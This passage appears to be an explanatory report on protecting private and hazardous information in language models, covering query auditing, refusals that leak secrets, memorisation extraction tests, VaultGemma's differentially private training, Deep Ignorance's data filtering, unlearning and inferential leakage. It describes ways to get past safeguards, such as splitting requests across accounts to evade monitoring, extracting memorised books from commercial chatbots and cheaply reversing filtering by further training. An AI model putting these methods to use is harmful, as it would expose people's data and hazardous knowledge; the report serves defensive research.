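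In public the agency was more combative. In a statement in March, ABS (2019) called the academics' claims "incorrect and alarmist". It argued that nobody could reconstruct the entire census through TableBuilder because the tool does not contain all of it. It also objected that the analysis left out protections such as user registration and monitoring. In a letter published in April, ABS (2019) said it had not told the researchers about all its protections, but had introduced measures to address the "theoretical vulnerability" they had found.

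One small count can be enough to single out a person, so the point about the entire census, though fair, doesn't rebut the main finding. The value of the other protections is harder to judge. Asghar and Kaafar welcome tighter control over who can use the tool, but they doubt that monitoring can reliably detect an attack. An attacker can scatter the revealing questions among ordinary ones, and an analyst who is only comparing men and women across occupations may ask questions like the attacker's. It is also unclear what limit on the number of questions would be safe. A hundred questions were enough to recover most counts in the test, and a researcher can need that many for one modest table.

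Bailie and Chien (2019), in *ABS perturbation methodology through the lens of differential privacy*, concluded that adding noise protects against disclosure in census tables. Users can cancel out the noise by asking enough questions, but the protection may still hold in practice if few users do so.

### Auditing a conversation

A developer could try to audit a chatbot by recording each user's questions and refusing any whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal something the developer wants to withhold. This is reasonable because a user can split a hazardous request into harmless-looking parts, but a chatbot lacks most of what makes database auditing precise.

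An auditor has to track what each user has already learned, but people can open several chatbot accounts or divide their questions among friends. A database can guard against such collusion by treating all its users as one person with a single history. This would be impractical for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, who have already asked almost everything. The software would have to refuse nearly every new question on a sensitive subject. AI companies that monitor each user's history separately avoid this problem, but they can miss an attack spread across accounts they cannot connect.

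Free text makes it hard even to recognise a repeated question. TableBuilder identifies a question by the people it selects, so the wording doesn't matter. A chatbot may receive the same request presented as homework, as part of a novel or in another language. Software can estimate whether two requests mean the same thing, but it has no equivalent of TableBuilder's combined key, which is always identical for the same group of people.

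It is also unclear what a user can deduce from a model's answers. Answers from a salary database form equations that either determine someone's pay or don't. There is no such test for hazardous knowledge, so experts or another model have to assess how much a set of answers reveals. Researchers have only begun to measure this leakage.

Even a perfect auditor can fail when people have information from other sources. Someone who already knows two of the three values can work out the third from the sum of 15, although a stranger can't work out any of them. The auditor has no record of what people have learned elsewhere, and neither does a chatbot's developer.

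Some lessons hold without an exact test. A system that checks each question separately can miss a differencing attack, whether it returns numbers or sentences. Treating identical requests the same way stops people from retrying until they get an answer, although TableBuilder shows that a patient attacker can find other questions to ask.

### Refusals are outputs too

The finding about refusals applies best to models. A refusal is also an output, and it can reveal information whenever the decision to refuse depends on the secret.

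Suppose a chatbot has learned where a woman lives, and a stalker asks about one street after another. If the chatbot answers "no" for each wrong street and refuses only when the street is right, the refusal reveals which street she lives on. Similarly, if a filter blocks text only when it matches a training document, blocking a passage confirms that the document was in the training data. With hazardous knowledge, a model might explain why several approaches fail but refuse to discuss the one that works, which would show the user which approach to pursue.

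Simulatable auditing suggests fixing this by basing the decision whether to answer on the question and the earlier conversation, without using the true answer. The chatbot should refuse to confirm or rule out any street, including the wrong ones. A developer can test such a rule by checking whether someone who did not know the secret could have predicted every refusal.

As in a database, the drawback is that the system refuses more harmless questions. A friend who wants to check whether an old address is out of date gets no help, and a vaccine researcher may be unable to discuss approaches that pose no danger. Refusing only the few most dangerous questions inconveniences fewer people, but an attacker learns more from each refusal. Refusing a whole topic that everyone already knows to be dangerous reveals almost nothing, but it blocks far more legitimate work. A developer can limit the leak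 by following boundaries that are already public, such as a government's list of controlled pathogens, so that a refusal reveals only that the pathogen is on the list.

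## Keeping private text out of a model: VaultGemma

Query auditing and refusals act on answers, so a developer has to anticipate every question that might draw out a private passage. If the model never stored the passage, no series of questions can recover it. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained from the start with differential privacy, the privacy guarantee used in the 2020 Census. The guarantee limits what the model can learn from any one short stretch of text, but not what it can learn from many texts that contain the same information.

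### Testing whether a model has stored a passage

In the most common test, the tester gives a model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it continues with the other 50. A match of that length is rarely luck. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would still produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

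In the standard version, the model always picks the most probable next token, so the tester sees one continuation per passage and can miss text the model has stored. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open research model. Its continuation matched the training text for 36 tokens, then strayed because the correct 37th token was only the second most probable. Chatbots usually choose among the probable tokens at random, and with that setting the model would produce the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

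Hayes and colleagues therefore measure a probability instead of recording a yes or no. Multiplying the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens gives q, the chance of extracting the passage in one attempt. The chance of extracting it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 16.2%, 14 attempts give a better than 90% chance of extracting the text. A tester can calculate q in a single pass through the text, without generating thousands of answers. Repeated attempts matter most for things like phone numbers, because an attacker can check each candidate by other means and discard the wrong ones. Of 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, the standard test extracted 3.07% from Pythia 12B, while unlimited attempts would have extracted up to 16.07%. Both rates are higher for text that occurs several times in the training data.

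A correct completion doesn't always show that the model stored the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a test in which capable models reproduced training passages at a high rate, but reproduced similar passages from outside the training data just as often. The models were copying words already in the prompt. Testers therefore need a baseline, as in the census dispute. They should measure the probability the model assigns to comparable unseen text, and count a passage as memorized only if its probability is clearly higher.

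Membership inference instead tests whether a text was in the training data at all. This can be sensitive even if the model never reproduces the text. If a developer trained a model on a clinic's records, showing that someone's record was among them reveals that the person was a patient. The tester looks for indirect signs, such as an unusually small prediction error on the text, but some texts are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, note that the method usually needs calibration and that researchers dispute its reliability on large language models. When the training data is public, anyone can search it instead.

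### What recent models repeat

Most models repeat little of their training data on average, but some texts are extreme exceptions. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 200 books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but it had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Passages it would complete at least half the time covered 43% of the Harry Potter text, and those it would complete at least 1% of the time covered 91%. For the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*, passages meeting the 1% threshold covered 0.4% of the text. In books published after Llama's training data ended, no passage came close to the researchers' minimum probability of 0.1%, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations.

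The extra safeguards on commercial chatbots have not always worked. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from August and September 2025 that recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Most experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. Models released since then may behave differently.

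These tests measure what a determined person can extract. Barmina and colleagues also measured how often models repeat training text when nobody is trying to make them. They used OLMo 3 32B and two smaller models whose full training data is public, and searched that data for every output. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, at most 0.03% of outputs were exact copies of 50 tokens or more. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, the rate was 0.14% to 0.52%. With no prompt or a single common word, the models often copied as much as they did from document openings, but most of what they copied was duplicated licences, code and templates.

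Accidental leaks of private text therefore look rare in ordinary use, but a rate of 0.03% would still mean 300 copied outputs in every million.

### Filters that block exact copies

A developer can compare each output with the training data and block exact copies. In 2022, GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had an optional filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a stricter filter to see how much this approach could achieve. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a run of tokens found in the training data. If so, the model has to choose another.

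Searching 800 gigabytes of text at every step would be too slow, so the researchers used a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses an entry but occasionally gives a false match. Theirs took up only 1.6 gigabytes because it left out any run of ten tokens that occurred just once. Including those would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. The smaller index works better for famous texts than for private ones, since a private email may well occur only once.

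The filter stopped exact copying, but the models still leaked near-copies of training text, with misspellings, different punctuation, or "&" in place of "and". Copilot's own filter let through memorised code in which only the variable names had changed. In the worst case, counting near-copies doubled the number of memorised passages the researchers found.

Later work suggests that exact matching misses more as models grow. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of continuations that differ from the original by at most five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. Counting these near-copies raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to at least 2.57% for OLMo 2 32B on a sample of Wikipedia text. For *The Great Gatsby*, it added 76 passages with the smallest Llama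 2 model and 1,606 with the largest. Under the test's settings, the largest model could not have produced 1,289 of those 1,606 passages exactly, so a filter for exact copies would not have blocked them. A typical difference was a space next to a dash.

Even a check for similar wording can miss memorised computer code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) ran the functions that a model wrote and found memorised ones that behaved like the training code but looked too different for a text comparison to catch.

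A developer could loosen the filter's matching rule to catch more near-copies, but the filter would then block more quotations, standard clauses and common code. No setting would catch a private fact that the model paraphrases.

### Limiting what each example can teach

Differentially private training changes how a model learns instead of checking its output. In ordinary training, each update averages the weight adjustments from a batch of text sequences and applies the result. An unusual passage can produce a very large adjustment, and enough large adjustments can store its wording in the weights.

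The private version makes two changes. The software first caps the size of each sequence's adjustment, which researchers call clipping. If gᵢ is the adjustment for sequence i and C is the cap, then

clipped gᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, C / size of gᵢ).

With a cap of 1, an adjustment of size 0.5 stays as it is, and one of size 8 shrinks to 1. The software then sums the clipped adjustments, adds random noise proportional to the cap C, and divides by the number of sequences in the batch. The cap is necessary because no fixed amount of noise could hide a contribution of unlimited size.

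A separate calculation tracks the total privacy loss over training. Each update uses part of the privacy budget, as each published table did in the 2020 Census. Selecting sequences at random reduces the privacy loss from each update, because an attacker can't tell which updates included a given sequence. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes the software library that provided components for VaultGemma.

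Google trained VaultGemma with 100,000 updates, each using about 518,000 sequences. The training data has 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence was used in about four updates on average. In any one direction, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the cap, enough to blur one sequence's contribution. But if 1% of the sequences in a batch all pushed the weights in the same direction by the full cap, their combined effect would be more than 8,000 times as large as the noise. Private training needs such large batches so that shared patterns stand out from the noise.

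Once training ends, the developer can publish the weights and let people ask any number of questions without adding to the privacy loss. The averaging attack on TableBuilder has no equivalent here because every answer comes from the same noisy weights.

### What VaultGemma achieved

VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters. Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 in ten billion. The guarantee protects a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. The software split long documents across several sequences and combined short ones into a single sequence.

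An epsilon of 2 also limits membership inference. Someone who starts out 50% sure that a sequence was in the training data can become at most about 88% sure by studying the model. This limit applies to any test, including ones not yet invented.

To test for memorisation, Google took about a million samples from the training data and gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each. The model reproduced none of the continuations, even allowing for changes to up to 10% of the text. Google detected some memorisation in all the ordinary Gemma models. The result is consistent with the guarantee but is weak evidence on its own. Small models memorise less, and one attempt per passage can miss text that repeated sampling would find.

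The protection made the model much less capable. The table gives percentage scores from the report and test names from the model card, Google's *vaultgemma 1b*. Gemma 3 1B is an ordinary model of the same size, and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
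| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma scores lower than Gemma 3 on all six tests and lower than GPT-2 on three of them. Google says it is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3's newer training methods may explain some of the gap between it and VaultGemma.

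The largest gap is in general knowledge, and a later study found a similar weakness. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopaedia articles and used software to check each claim against the real article. On science topics, the software found support for 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2, whose training data predates the articles. The software's scores often differed from human judgments, but the human judges also found more errors in a privately trained model than in an ordinary one.

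When a model trained with differential privacy hasn't learned a fact, it often makes one up. If someone asks for a stranger's address, the model may keep the real address private but give a false one that sends the person to the wrong house. A developer would therefore also have to train the model to respond that it doesn't have the information.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the announcement on Google's research blog, describes the model as the largest open one trained from scratch with differential privacy. No larger one seems to have followed in 2026. Some of the team have since worked on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) covers tools for doing this privately.

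Private fine-tuning takes less compute than private training from scratch, but it protects only the data added at that stage, so anything the model memorised earlier stays in it. The model may also learn little from private fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on articles that included AI topics it had never seen. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on those topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning raised it only to 33.8% with an epsilon of 16, and lowered it slightly, to 31.6%, with an epsilon of 8.

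### When a secret appears more than once

VaultGemma's guarantee compares a model trained with a particular sequence to one trained without it. If a secret appears in k sequences, the relevant comparison is with a model trained without any of them. Removing the sequences one at a time applies the limit k times:

P[output with all k] ≤ e^(kε) × P[output with none] + δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

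With an epsilon of 2, one sequence can raise the probability of an output by a factor of at most about 7.4, plus the tiny delta. For ten sequences, the limit on that factor is about 485 million.

Suppose a model trained without a certain password would produce it once in a billion attempts. If the password appears in one training sequence, the guarantee keeps the rate below eight in a billion, but if it appears in ten, the guarantee allows a rate of up to 49%. At 13 sequences, the delta term alone exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the rate.

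These are upper limits, and a more detailed analysis of the noise could give tighter ones. A model may well not learn a password it has seen ten times. In another experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, a small GPT-2 model trained on invented facts with an epsilon of 30 needed to see a fact 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data to learn it. With an epsilon of 13 or less, it didn't learn any facts even with that much repetition. The numbers would be different for VaultGemma, which had far more data and much larger batches, but the experiment shows that a model can learn far less than the guarantee permits.

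Repetition is common in training data. Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate unit. If a document is short enough to fit in one sequence, seven copies weaken the guarantee by raising the factor to about 1.2 million. A person's address may also appear in a court filing, an old directory and several emails. Sinha and McKenna say it would be better to protect all of a user's data as a single unit where developers can tell whose data is whose. That works for messages on a phone, but a web page may mention dozens of people and have no clear owner.

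Removing duplicates before training reduces the problem, because private training gives its strongest protection to text that occurs once. A developer can delete the copies it finds, then rely on the noise added in training to protect rare text it overlooked. But a search for copies will miss the same fact stated in different words.

### Why general knowledge gets through

The guarantee is deliberately weak against repeated information. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter standard: published statistics should reveal nothing about a person that a reader couldn't have learned without the statistics. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor later proved that no useful publication can meet this standard against readers with arbitrary outside knowledge.

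In Dwork's example, a reader knows that a certain woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, but doesn't know the average. Publishing the average from a survey reveals her height to that reader, even if she never took part in the survey. The general proof uses the same idea. If a publication contains information that readers couldn't have predicted, that information can serve as the key to a coded message about someone's secret, and a reader who already has the message can then decode it.

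Differential privacy therefore limits only what one record adds, so researchers can still publish the finding that smoking causes cancer, an example Dwork also used.

The same reasoning applies to a language model. Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but it can generally supply information found in many sequences. A developer wants this for a diary entry or a password that someone posted once by mistake. Unlike deleting documents or blocking outputs, it doesn't require the developer to find the text first.

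Hazardous knowledge is usually in the second group. A model trained on hundreds of papers about how a pathogen spreads can satisfy the guarantee and still explain the subject. A memorisation test would not detect this either, because the model can explain it in its own words.

Private training might make a model less dangerous by making it worse at science, as VaultGemma's scores suggest. But that loss affects vaccine research as much as weapons research, and it would shrink as training methods improved. The guarantee may not cover even a dangerous method that appears in only one paper. A 7,500-word paper fills about ten sequences, and if the method comes up in all of them, the limit on what the model can learn about it is the factor of 485 million.

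## Removing hazardous documents before training: Deep Ignorance

Private training barely affects knowledge that appears in hundreds of papers. To keep it out, a developer can delete those papers before training. A model cannot reproduce a passage that was not in its training data, although it may still infer a missing fact from others. Filtering can remove a subject however often it appears, but unlike private training, it does nothing about text the filter misses.

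Some developers already filter hazardous documents out of their training data. OpenAI, for example, reports in its documentation for an open-weight model that it removed harmful data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Companies rarely disclose how much they remove or what difference it makes. The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained models from scratch on the same data with different filters, so they could attribute differences in the results to the filtering.

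### A filter in two stages

The first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 papers that experts had labelled as related to biological threats. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples estimates whether each of the other documents is about the hazardous subject.

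Looking up words takes little computation, and more than 90% of the 410 million web documents needed no further check. Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. The computing contract for all the project's training runs cost $476,000.

In a test on scientific papers, the blocklist caught 98% of the threat-related ones, but only 58% of the papers it flagged were threat-related. That share fell to 44% when the test also included web pages.

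Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more science and worked questions. Deep Ignorance compares two main filters. The strong filter used only the blocklist and deleted every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first phase, but in the second it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared, and deleted only 4.96%.

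### Testing for hazardous knowledge with harmless questions

An exam on building weapons would be dangerous to publish, so researchers use proxy tests of harmless facts that someone with the hazardous knowledge would probably also know. The best-known one in biology is WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by experts. One question is why microbiologists and historians find it hard to tell a natural epidemic from a deliberate attack.

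Guessing among four options should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a completion test, which doesn't list the options in the prompt. The software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and takes the most probable as the model's choice.

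| Test (% correct) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, completion | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (57 school and university subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

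On the completion test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, the weak filter only halved the margin above chance, from 18 points to 9. The researchers suspect that some of the remaining margin came from skill at taking tests. They also checked whether the filtered models merely lacked practice with the format. Extra practice on general multiple-choice questions raised both filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about two points, so the gap between them remained.

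The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered any general test score. The rise on LAMBADA is hard to attribute to the missing biology text, which suggests that a single score can move several points for unrelated reasons.

These are weak models by current standards, and the proxy test measures recall of facts rather than the ability to plan or troubleshoot laboratory work. A model that scores at chance lacks the facts in the test but could still help an attacker.

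### Durability under further training

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues also measured how long the effect of filtering lasted. After 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, the filtered models' scores had risen but were still below those of the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles also broke those safeguards, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

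The team's blog post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, calls this resistance rather than robustness, because enough good data would eventually overcome it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost under $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect collecting the text to be harder, since the experts behind the WMDP tests and datasets spent over $200,000 on them. This is one reason for the proposals to restrict access to some biological data, described in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

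The researchers also tried adding false documents about the same subjects to the training data. This failed to suppress the knowledge and often raised the filtered models' scores on the proxy test. The researchers suspect that the false text still familiarised the models with biological terms, which helped them guess.

### When someone supplies the missing text

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but the model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues made a new set of questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Many chatbots now search the web before answering, so a filtered model could often find information that its developer had removed from the training data.

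Circuit breaking, which is further training that disrupts a model's processing of a chosen subject, did prevent most of these open-book answers, so it works well alongside filtering. But none of the defences in the study withstood every combination of attacks.

It is unclear how much this weakness matters. A person with a search engine can find any paper the model can, so the model may add little. The open-book test also gave the model the right abstract, which a novice might not know to look for. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model trained without the hazardous documents might also search badly. Its authors knew of no direct test of this on complex, realistic tasks.

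### Anthropic's experiment and token filtering

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a similar experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that the score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general tests. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed

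(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

of the margin above chance. The weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 50% on its multiple-choice test. The models and questions were different, so this is only a rough comparison, but in both experiments a good deal of the measured knowledge survived.

Chen and colleagues also found that a good classifier doesn't necessarily make a good filter. Of the classifiers they tested on artificial documents, a large Claude model with written instructions did best. But when they used it to double-check the choices of a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions instead of lower. They think this happened because the artificial documents were too unlike real web pages. A developer therefore needs to judge a filter by testing a model trained on the filtered data, which is much more expensive.

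Both projects deleted whole documents, whereas *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered individual tokens. A classifier marks the tokens that belong to the unwanted subject. Those tokens either stay in the text but the model isn't trained to predict them, or they are replaced with a blank marker. An article on indoor farming that mentions *E. coli* can stay in the training data without its medical phrases.

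Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the related subject the models should retain. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, it did no better than one trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and did not affect other subjects.

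The researchers added errors to the classifier's labels and found that even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it also removes more harmless text.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because the most capable models are far larger than these. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses or from a few examples in a prompt.

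### Unlearning as the alternative

A developer who cannot afford to retrain a model from scratch can instead use unlearning, which is further training meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. One leading method, RMU, pushes the model's internal response to the unwanted subject towards a random pattern while keeping its response to other text much the same.

Unlearning was easier to reverse than filtering in Rathi and Radford's comparison. The unlearned model started further from normal performance on medical text than the filtered models, which can make unlearning look more thorough. But to regain that performance, the model with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as much training text as the unlearned model, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much. Document filtering's advantage here was much smaller than the one *Deep Ignorance* found over its own after-the-fact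 safeguards, so the size of the benefit depends on the methods and models tested.

Even a perfect filter has no guaranteed durability. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) treats training as a channel that carries information from the data into the weights. Let H be a sample of harmful documents, drawn independently of the safe ones, and let Θ be the weights of a model trained only on the safe ones. Then the information they share is

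I(H; Θ) = 0,

because nothing about that sample could have reached the weights. But the equation doesn't limit what the model learned about the subject from safe documents, or how quickly it would learn the rest. The paper reports that it could reverse the order in which two *Deep Ignorance* models recovered without changing their training data or their behaviour. If so, a slow recovery in one test is not a dependable sign of missing knowledge.

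More recently, researchers have looked for methods between the two. *DETER* (2026) keeps the hazardous documents and uses them during the original training to make the subject harder to learn later. It compares this method mainly with filtering.

### A genome model trained without certain viruses

Evo 2 learns from DNA instead of text. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), it trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. Excluding genomes by host type sets a much clearer boundary than a blocklist can draw around a topic in ordinary text.

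The developers' own checks suggested this had worked. ScienceBlog reports that the model did no better than chance on some tasks involving these viruses, and that attempts to obtain harmful viral proteins produced sequences the team called "effectively random".

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) later concluded, in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, that excluding data is a weak safeguard on its own. Further training restored the missing ability quickly in some cases and barely at all in others. Even before further training, the model's internal signals contained useful information about the excluded viruses.

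Nobody has published an Evo 2 trained on the full data, so these studies can't show how much the exclusion removed. Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison with a family of protein models, training versions of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but made almost no difference for other proteins. Even in the largest model, less than $80 of computing restored the lost performance.

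The average loss also greatly overstated the filter's effect on many viruses. In the largest model, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 77.5% of the total loss in predicting viral sequences.

### False positives, gaps and missing intervals

An agency that withholds cells and a developer who deletes documents must both choose between a strict rule that removes harmless material and a lenient one that misses some of what it should remove. Even after the classifier's second check, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* deleted an encyclopaedia article on a college basketball tournament cancelled in the pandemic, a news story about oil prices and a question about protecting software from copying. It also deleted medical papers on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B.

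A developer cannot find the documents a filter misses as reliably as a statistical agency's software finds an overlooked figure in a table. If a thousand documents describe a technique and the filter catches 98% of them, the model still trains on twenty. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from stray phrases in English pages.

A filter can also remove material related to a hazardous topic, much as an agency adds complementary suppressions. Maiwald and colleagues' strictest filter removed viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms. But it is unclear how much related material to remove. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

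Protein models can learn something about viruses from non-viral proteins. When Maiwald and colleagues enlarged a model trained on all the data, its predictions about viral mutations improved. Models trained without any viral proteins still achieved about 36% of that improvement, although the uncertainty is wide, from 13% to 60%. A capable language model may similarly fill in missing steps from ordinary chemistry and biology. Its developer can't calculate how close it could get, whereas a census agency can calculate how closely a withheld cell could be estimated.

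### Measuring what biologists lose

General tests can miss most of the damage. Suppose 1% of a model's users study infectious diseases, and the share of their questions that it answers well falls from 80% to 40%. The average for all users falls by only 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for random variation.

O'Brien and colleagues tested school and university biology separately, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous ones. Their measure of usefulness therefore didn't cover the people most likely to notice the missing papers. Chen and colleagues came closer to covering them by tracking performance in chemistry and biology, which fell most when their filter was too aggressive.

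The questions behind the proxy score are harmless, and one group covers viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy. When a filtered model gets those questions wrong, the developer records an improvement in safety, even though a gene-therapy researcher would get a worse answer from the model.

A better measure would use tasks that virologists, vaccine developers and infectious-disease doctors do, such as interpreting an unusual test result or summarising the evidence on a treatment. The developer should report each group's results separately and give the largest loss as well as the average. It should also count how many papers the filter removed from each field, since a benchmark may miss a small speciality. Experts would have to choose the tasks carefully, because some legitimate work requires hazardous knowledge.

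The same tests should compare the filtered model with and without relevant papers in the prompt. The open-book results suggest that a researcher who knows which paper to supply might lose little, but one who relies on the model for unfamiliar ideas might lose a lot. Supplying papers may help less with specialised models, which work with sequences rather than text. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* reports that biosafety concerns and technical problems have limited the use of the Evo and ESM models in virology. *Protein Set Transformer* lists similar restrictions elsewhere, including a block on predictions for certain viral proteins on the public server for the protein model AlphaFold 3. For these tools, developers could measure the loss directly by comparing filtered and unfiltered versions on the viruses a laboratory studies, as Maiwald and colleagues did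 for whole viral families.

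## Measuring what a series of harmless answers gives away

A model trained on filtered data can still answer many questions about ordinary biology and chemistry, and those answers may together reveal something its developer meant to withhold. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much a series of answers reveals. It is the most direct attempt so far to apply privacy theory to hazardous knowledge.

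### Why judging each answer separately fails

Most safety tests of chatbots try to make a model produce a forbidden text and record whether it did. Such tests suit jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Glukhov and colleagues call people who use jailbreaks security adversaries. An inferential adversary instead collects permitted answers and deduces the forbidden information from them, much as a user of a salary database can subtract one permitted total from another to find one person's salary. A filter that checks each answer separately may find nothing to block, because no single answer is dangerous.

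Glukhov and colleagues compare this failure to the way removing names fails to protect confidential records. They want developers to limit how much a model's answers add to an attacker's knowledge, using a bound like the one in differential privacy.

### Scoring a change in belief

Their measure, impermissible information leakage, compares how strongly someone believes the correct forbidden answer before and after questioning the model:

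leakage = belief after × log(belief after / belief before).

Suppose someone has no idea which of four answers is right, so they give the correct one a 25% chance. After a series of harmless-looking exchanges, they are 90% sure of it. The leakage is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.25), or about 1.15.

| Belief before | Belief after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 1.15 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.53 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.98 |
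| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.02 |
| 25% | 10% | −0.09 |

The third and fourth rows show why the formula multiplies by the final belief. Belief rises ninefold in both, so the logarithm alone would give them the same score, although a person who is 0.9% sure still knows almost nothing. The score in the last row is negative because the model's answers misled the user. Someone who already knew the answer scores zero, in line with the baseline principle from the census dispute.

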